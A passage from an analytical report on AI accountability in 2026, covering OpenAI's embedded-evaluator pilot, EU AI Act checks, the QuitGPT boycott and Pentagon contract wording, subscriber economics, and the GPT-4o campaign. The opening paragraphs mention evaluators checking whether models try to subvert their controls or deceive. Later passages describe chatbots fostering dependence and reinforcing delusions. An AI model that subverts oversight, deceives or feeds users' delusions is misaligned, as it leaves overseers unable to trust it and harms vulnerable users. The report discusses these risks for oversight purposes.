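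A partial version of the idea began in November 2026. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes this promise as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic, much as the other tuna canners followed StarKist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that its models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment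 Pilot with OpenAI*.

The assessors have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none could read its internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo had said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent a definitive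 finding.

OpenAI decides who enters and for how long, so assessors who want to return have some reason to avoid offending it. Apollo did negotiate the right to disclose the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether it found nothing or OpenAI did not let it look. They can't tell this from an ISO badge. Outside reports can also create public pressure. METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR.

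### Compulsory checks in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires some checks before high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can be sold. These checks apply to the systems, not to companies as a whole. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding high-risk duties until 2027 and 2028, according to CEPA. In July 2026 Europe's standards bodies published the first standard meant to help companies comply. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring that presumption.

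The compulsory checks are not always independent. In 2020 the Commission proposed that existing auditing bodies assess high-risk systems, though Cihon and colleagues thought these bodies lacked the necessary expertise in AI. The law as adopted lets the providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the new standard concerns how providers organise and document their quality controls. The main difference is that providers are legally required to follow the rules, while ISO certification is voluntary.

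Most of the high-risk rules would not have applied to the incidents of 2026, which involved general-purpose models during development and testing. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, the Act's separate duties for the most powerful of these models, including a duty to report serious incidents, are already in force.

Compulsory rules favour companies that can afford the paperwork. CEPA expects large companies to get the ISO certificate and meet the European standard, and small ones to struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

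## The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

AI companies get certificates mainly to reassure business customers, whereas QuitGPT, a campaign that began in January 2026, asked the public to stop using ChatGPT. At the start of March, after a weekend of protest, OpenAI changed a contract with the American military. The campaign had started over a different issue, and none of its demands concerned how OpenAI trains its models, although the contract change makes the boycott look like a quick success.

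### A donation and a recruitment tool

The boycott's organisers had two early grievances, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The first was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, as public records showed. The second was that the immigration agency ICE used a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés, though TechRadar thought this connection to OpenAI tenuous.

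The QuitGPT website soon listed many more complaints. The organisers accused OpenAI of funding opponents of AI regulation, abandoning its nonprofit mission and planning to put advertisements in ChatGPT. They also blamed the chatbot for leaving some users emotionally dependent or out of touch with reality. But in February they demanded only that OpenAI's executives stop all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the technology industry's main election fund. The Brockmans had given the $25 million personally, so cancelled subscriptions could influence them mainly by embarrassing them.

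The organisers later demanded that OpenAI also refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the nonprofit Psst.org, they said they would stop only when OpenAI had met both demands and the changes had been verified. They also said they were "not an anti-AI movement". They made no demands about training data, data workers' pay, or safety testing. The complaints about delusions and dependence came closest to addressing development practices, since a developer can influence how a model treats vulnerable users, but the organisers never turned them into a demand.

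### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement

QuitGPT became famous because of a dispute that began between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why Anthropic was refusing the department's terms. The department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

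Anthropic asked for the surveillance exception because the law lets agencies buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose targets without people, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The department had threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it did not give way.

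Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 27 February OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two limits as Anthropic's and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI relied partly on technical controls. The models would run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's safety filters, so the military could not install them in a weapon. But the contract let the department use them for "all lawful purposes", which is very close to the condition Anthropic had rejected.

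Critics doubted that the agreement would prevent surveillance, and Sam Altman answered questions from them on X. On Monday 2 March, three days after the agreement, OpenAI published additional clauses.

### How the wording changed

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
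| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Covered by the ban on deliberate tracking |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | The department says they will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change |
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change |

If an agency bought the location records of 100,000 phones, its lawyers could argue under the first version that data on sale to anyone is not private, or that monitoring with some limits is not "unconstrained". The added clauses name commercially acquired data, so using it to follow particular Americans would clearly break the agreement. But if the agency were studying foreigners and the records also included Americans, it could argue that the tracking was not deliberate. The new ban also begins with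 "consistent with applicable laws", which leaves room for argument about whether it forbids anything the law permits.

The new language made a real improvement on surveillance but none on weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on it but not yet formally signed it. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages had only raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

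OpenAI says it can verify that the department keeps to the limits because it runs the safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved. Outsiders can't verify this because the work is classified. Tuna boats carried independent observers, but here OpenAI does the monitoring itself and would have to report on its own customer.

### Pledges, uninstalls and card payments

QuitGPT's own totals are the weakest evidence of how many people left. In February, TechRadar reported 17,000 pledges from people who said they had cancelled or would cancel, while Futurism reported over 700,000 supporters. Farrant's (2026) *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* reports that the organisers were claiming 1.5 million by 2 March, and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports a claim of 2.5 million. These larger totals include people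 who only shared posts about the boycott, so the growth from 17,000 partly reflects a looser definition.

The organisers later told Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined, and estimated that the boycott had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations and a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's market value. Psst.org had not verified these figures. The estimate of cancellations is plausible, but no one could have observed the fall in value, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year, so a $1.5 billion fall would mean that investors valued each dollar of lost annual revenue at about $31.

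App data show that people reacted to the agreement. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before. Uninstalls averaged three times their normal level over the four days to 3 March, which is about eight extra days' worth of ordinary uninstalls. Some of the people who deleted the app had never paid for it, and deleting it does not cancel a subscription.

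Card payments are better evidence because they show whether paying customers left. Indagari, a firm that analyses the card transactions of about 28 million Americans, found that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026). In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cited Indagari data showing a 75% rise since January. The two figures probably use different starting points or measures. Indagari also found that OpenAI was still adding paid subscribers quickly after the uninstalls, according to BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*. Claude's growth therefore did not come mainly from ChatGPT losing subscribers.

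Later subscriber totals show no collapse. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) put ChatGPT's paying subscribers at roughly 50 million in early March, and New England Public Media (2026) gave the same figure in June. These figures are too rounded to rule out a loss of a million subscribers or a gain of two million.

ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May, its first time below half, while Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures in Fortune (2026). But Alberto cites an earlier fall in its share of American mobile app use, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before the boycott had much of a following.

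ChatGPT's sales in Britain may have risen even as its market share fell. The University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge* reports that ChatGPT's share of British consumer spending on AI subscriptions fell from 74% to 53% between December 2025 and July 2026, while Claude's rose from 7% to 29%. The number of British subscribers has roughly doubled each year. If spending grew at the same rate, it rose by about half in those seven months, and spending on ChatGPT rose by about 7%.

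### Other reasons to switch

The steepest rise in Claude's new subscribers came from late January through February, according to EMARKETER. OpenAI did not reach its agreement until 27 February, so the agreement can't have caused most of that rise. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already in the news, so some people may have subscribed to reward the company for standing up to the Pentagon, which would count as a buycott.

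But Anthropic's new products are at least as good an explanation for Claude's growth. Claude Code, for programmers, and Claude Cowork, for office work, had been bringing in subscribers since January. Anthropic then made switching easier with a tool for importing what another chatbot remembered about its user, as Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* (2026) reported. In Britain, Claude's growth came partly from more expensive plans, especially among technical and professional workers, and people seldom choose those plans as a protest.

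OpenAI gave customers another reason to leave when it introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February, the same month as the Pentagon agreement. By 31 August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). Users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan, so the ads may have pushed some people to cancel and others to upgrade.

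Nobody has published a study that separates these causes. The method Gillingham and colleagues used for Tesla might work, since card records show where customers live. If politics caused the cancellations, ChatGPT should have lost more subscribers in Democratic counties than in Republican ones after 27 February. Advertisements and better rivals would presumably have affected both kinds of county.

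### Who pays for a chatbot

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how easily customers leave. Its data cover 114 billion American card transactions by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. To be more confident that they were seeing each person's main card, the researchers kept only months with at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

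In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for at least one of the four big services, including 2.4% who paid for OpenAI's and 0.5% who paid for Anthropic's. Nearly all of the subscribers had plans costing $30 a month or less. Most ChatGPT users have no subscription to cancel, so a boycott that works through subscriptions can recruit only from a small group.

The people who do pay leave often. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, reports the share of first-time subscribers still paying after a given time:

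| Time since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% |

Of every million people who start paying OpenAI, 230,000 stop within a month without any campaign, more than the 200,000 cancellations QuitGPT claims in total. According to CBS News, the bank PNC found that subscriptions last seven months on average and are "getting stickier", so retention may be improving, but it is still low. By comparison, Netflix and Spotify keep about 70% of their subscribers for a year.

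Egan and colleagues found that consumers like AI in general much more than they like any particular provider. Consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, the rate at which people switch to that company or renew with it rises by about 25% that month, according to an account of the paper by 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site.

Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, finding that new models enlarged the whole market and took few users from rivals. Both findings could be true, because a release can attract newcomers to every service while some existing customers also switch.

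Consumers are also very sensitive to price. The paper's estimated elasticity of about −4.6 means that a 1% price increase reduces subscribers by about 4.6%. For a 10% increase, Faisal gives a 46% fall, so a provider that added $2 to a $20 plan could lose nearly half its subscribers. The estimate is most reliable for small changes, and it comes from a model rather than an actual price increase of that size. Still, it is a problem for certification marks, because a developer that charged 10% more to cover licensed training data would need the mark to be worth at least $2 a month to most of its customers.

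Easy switching helps a boycott recruit but makes it hard to sustain. Someone who left ChatGPT in March because of the Pentagon agreement could return in April for a better model, and Egan and colleagues' results suggest that many people choose that way. The data leave out free use and business accounts, and may miss subscriptions bought through app stores.

### What a million cancellations would cost

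A subscriber on the standard plan pays $20 a month, or $240 a year. OpenAI was aiming for about $30 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Alberto. Egan and colleagues cite an estimate that consumer subscriptions brought in 60% of its revenue at the start of the year. On those figures, consumer subscriptions would bring in about $18 billion in 2026.

| Cancellations | Revenue lost in a year | Share of all revenue | Share of consumer revenue |
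|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (organisers' estimate) | $48 million | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | $240 million | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 4.5 million (everyone QuitGPT claims) | $1.08 billion | 3.6% | 6% |

The last row assumes that everyone who joined QuitGPT had a paid subscription and cancelled it, which is certainly false. The middle row also overstates the loss, because many of the subscribers who cancelled would have left within the year anyway. At OpenAI's normal retention rate, a new subscriber pays for about seven of the first twelve months, so a million cancellations would cost closer to $140 million. Long-standing subscribers are less likely to leave, so the true figure is probably between $140 million and the middle row's estimate.

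OpenAI loses very little money when free users leave. Its advertising revenue of $1 billion a year, spread over the roughly 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, would come to a little over a dollar per person. OpenAI also has to pay for the computing power that free users consume.

Such losses are small relative to OpenAI as a whole, but not relative to its military business. OpenAI's one-year Pentagon contract of June 2025 was worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). If the new agreement is worth about the same, between 0.8 and 1.4 million cancellations, or roughly 2 to 3% of OpenAI's subscribers, would offset its revenue. That is at least four times what the organisers claim to have achieved, but not implausible.

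This comparison leaves out the financial risk of refusing. Anthropic had just lost all its federal business and faced a designation that could have driven away other customers. OpenAI had reason to fear similar treatment, which could have cost it far more than one contract.

OpenAI is becoming less dependent on consumers, who provided about 75% of its revenue in 2024 and 60% by early 2026. Anthropic gets only about 20% of its revenue from consumers, so a similar boycott of Anthropic would do much less damage unless business customers joined in.

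### What moved OpenAI

OpenAI amended the contract within three days, before most cancelled subscriptions would have come up for renewal, so lost revenue can't explain the speed. However, the company could see the cancellations as they came in and may have worried about the trend.

Staff were also pressing for change. The Decoder reports that employees publicly questioned the deal while users were cancelling accounts and pushing Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter, according to Townhall (2026). In a message to employees that he later made public, Altman said that announcing the deal on a Friday had been a mistake and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He apologised for haste and appearances, which suggests that he was worried about reputation among staff as much as among customers.

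Anthropic's example probably determined what OpenAI changed. Amodei had objected on 26 February that agencies could buy Americans' data without a warrant, and the new clause on "commercially acquired" information addresses that objection. Reporters and employees could compare OpenAI's contract with Anthropic's published refusal. Without Anthropic's statement, critics would have had to find the gap themselves in wording that few of them were qualified to interpret.

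The Pentagon also had to agree. Its officials insisted that they had never wanted to spy on Americans, so they could accept a clause forbidding it without giving up anything they admitted to wanting. Altman approached Emil Michael, the official responsible for the contract, to rework it, and Axios reported that the deal appeared to be in danger unless they addressed surveillance.

QuitGPT's part in this is hard to separate from everyone else's. The organisers had spent weeks building an audience, which gave angry users something to join that weekend. But their only formal demand at the time concerned donations, which the contract changes did not address. They were still calling for both changes months later. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* describes a new statement from the campaign after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a possible stock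 market listing.

### The case for the boycott and the case against

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who promoted the campaign early on, argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, and that QuitGPT is both because it targets one company and quitting takes seconds. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he adds that OpenAI was on course to lose $14 billion in 2026 while its market share collapsed. Such a company depends on investors' confidence, so a visible loss of customers could matter more than the lost revenue. OpenAI's planned listing strengthens this argument, since King found that press coverage of boycotts can lower share prices.

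The organisers also want to make an example of OpenAI. If the campaign deters chief executives elsewhere from making political donations, it will have worked even if OpenAI never concedes. Supporters at the University of Edinburgh have gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over a million dollars a year, as much as about 4,200 individual subscriptions. Persuading institutions may therefore be a better use of campaigners' time than persuading individuals.

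Alberto is sceptical of the boycott's effect. He calculates that if ten million people stopped using ChatGPT and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about 1% of its users and about $120 million a year, or 0.4% of its revenue target. He considers Anthropic's lead among business customers and competition from Google much more serious threats than QuitGPT. The boycott's apparent successes mostly continue a decline that began when rivals' products improved.

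Sceptics can also point out that many people protested against a military contract by moving to Claude, whose maker also worked with the military. According to Amodei's statement, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks, and the department used Claude for intelligence analysis and planning operations. Felix, the student newspaper of Imperial College London, asked whether any AI company is safe from a boycott. People who objected to mass surveillance had a reason to prefer Anthropic, but those who objected to all military AI would have done better with one of the smaller services that QuitGPT recommended, such as Lumo or Confer.

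The sceptics are right that the boycott has not caused a large loss of revenue, but neither Nike nor Heinz gave in because of one. The organisers have a better argument about reputation, though their best evidence, the contract change, did not address their original complaint. It is unknown how much the campaign has deterred other executives from donating, and any who decided against it have little reason to say so.

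### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

An earlier campaign by ChatGPT users succeeded temporarily. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model whose warm manner many people had grown attached to. Users protested online, some threatened to cancel, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

These protesters wanted one specific thing, which OpenAI could grant quickly by putting an option back on a menu. They were also customers who liked the model, so OpenAI could keep them by restoring it, whereas it could not satisfy QuitGPT's supporters without changing its executives' politics. But nothing obliged OpenAI to keep the model, and it was free to remove it once the protest had died down. The Pentagon clauses should last longer because they are part of an agreement with another party, but the two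 parties can amend them again.

The GPT-4o campaign also dealt more directly with a developer's own decisions than QuitGPT did, since it concerned which model OpenAI should offer and how that model should behave. But QuitGPT's website cited the distress of users who lost GPT-4o as evidence of harmful dependence, and called the model one of the worst for reinforcing delusions. Bringing GPT-4o back permanently would have pleased the campaign's supporters and given QuitGPT's supporters another reason to leave.
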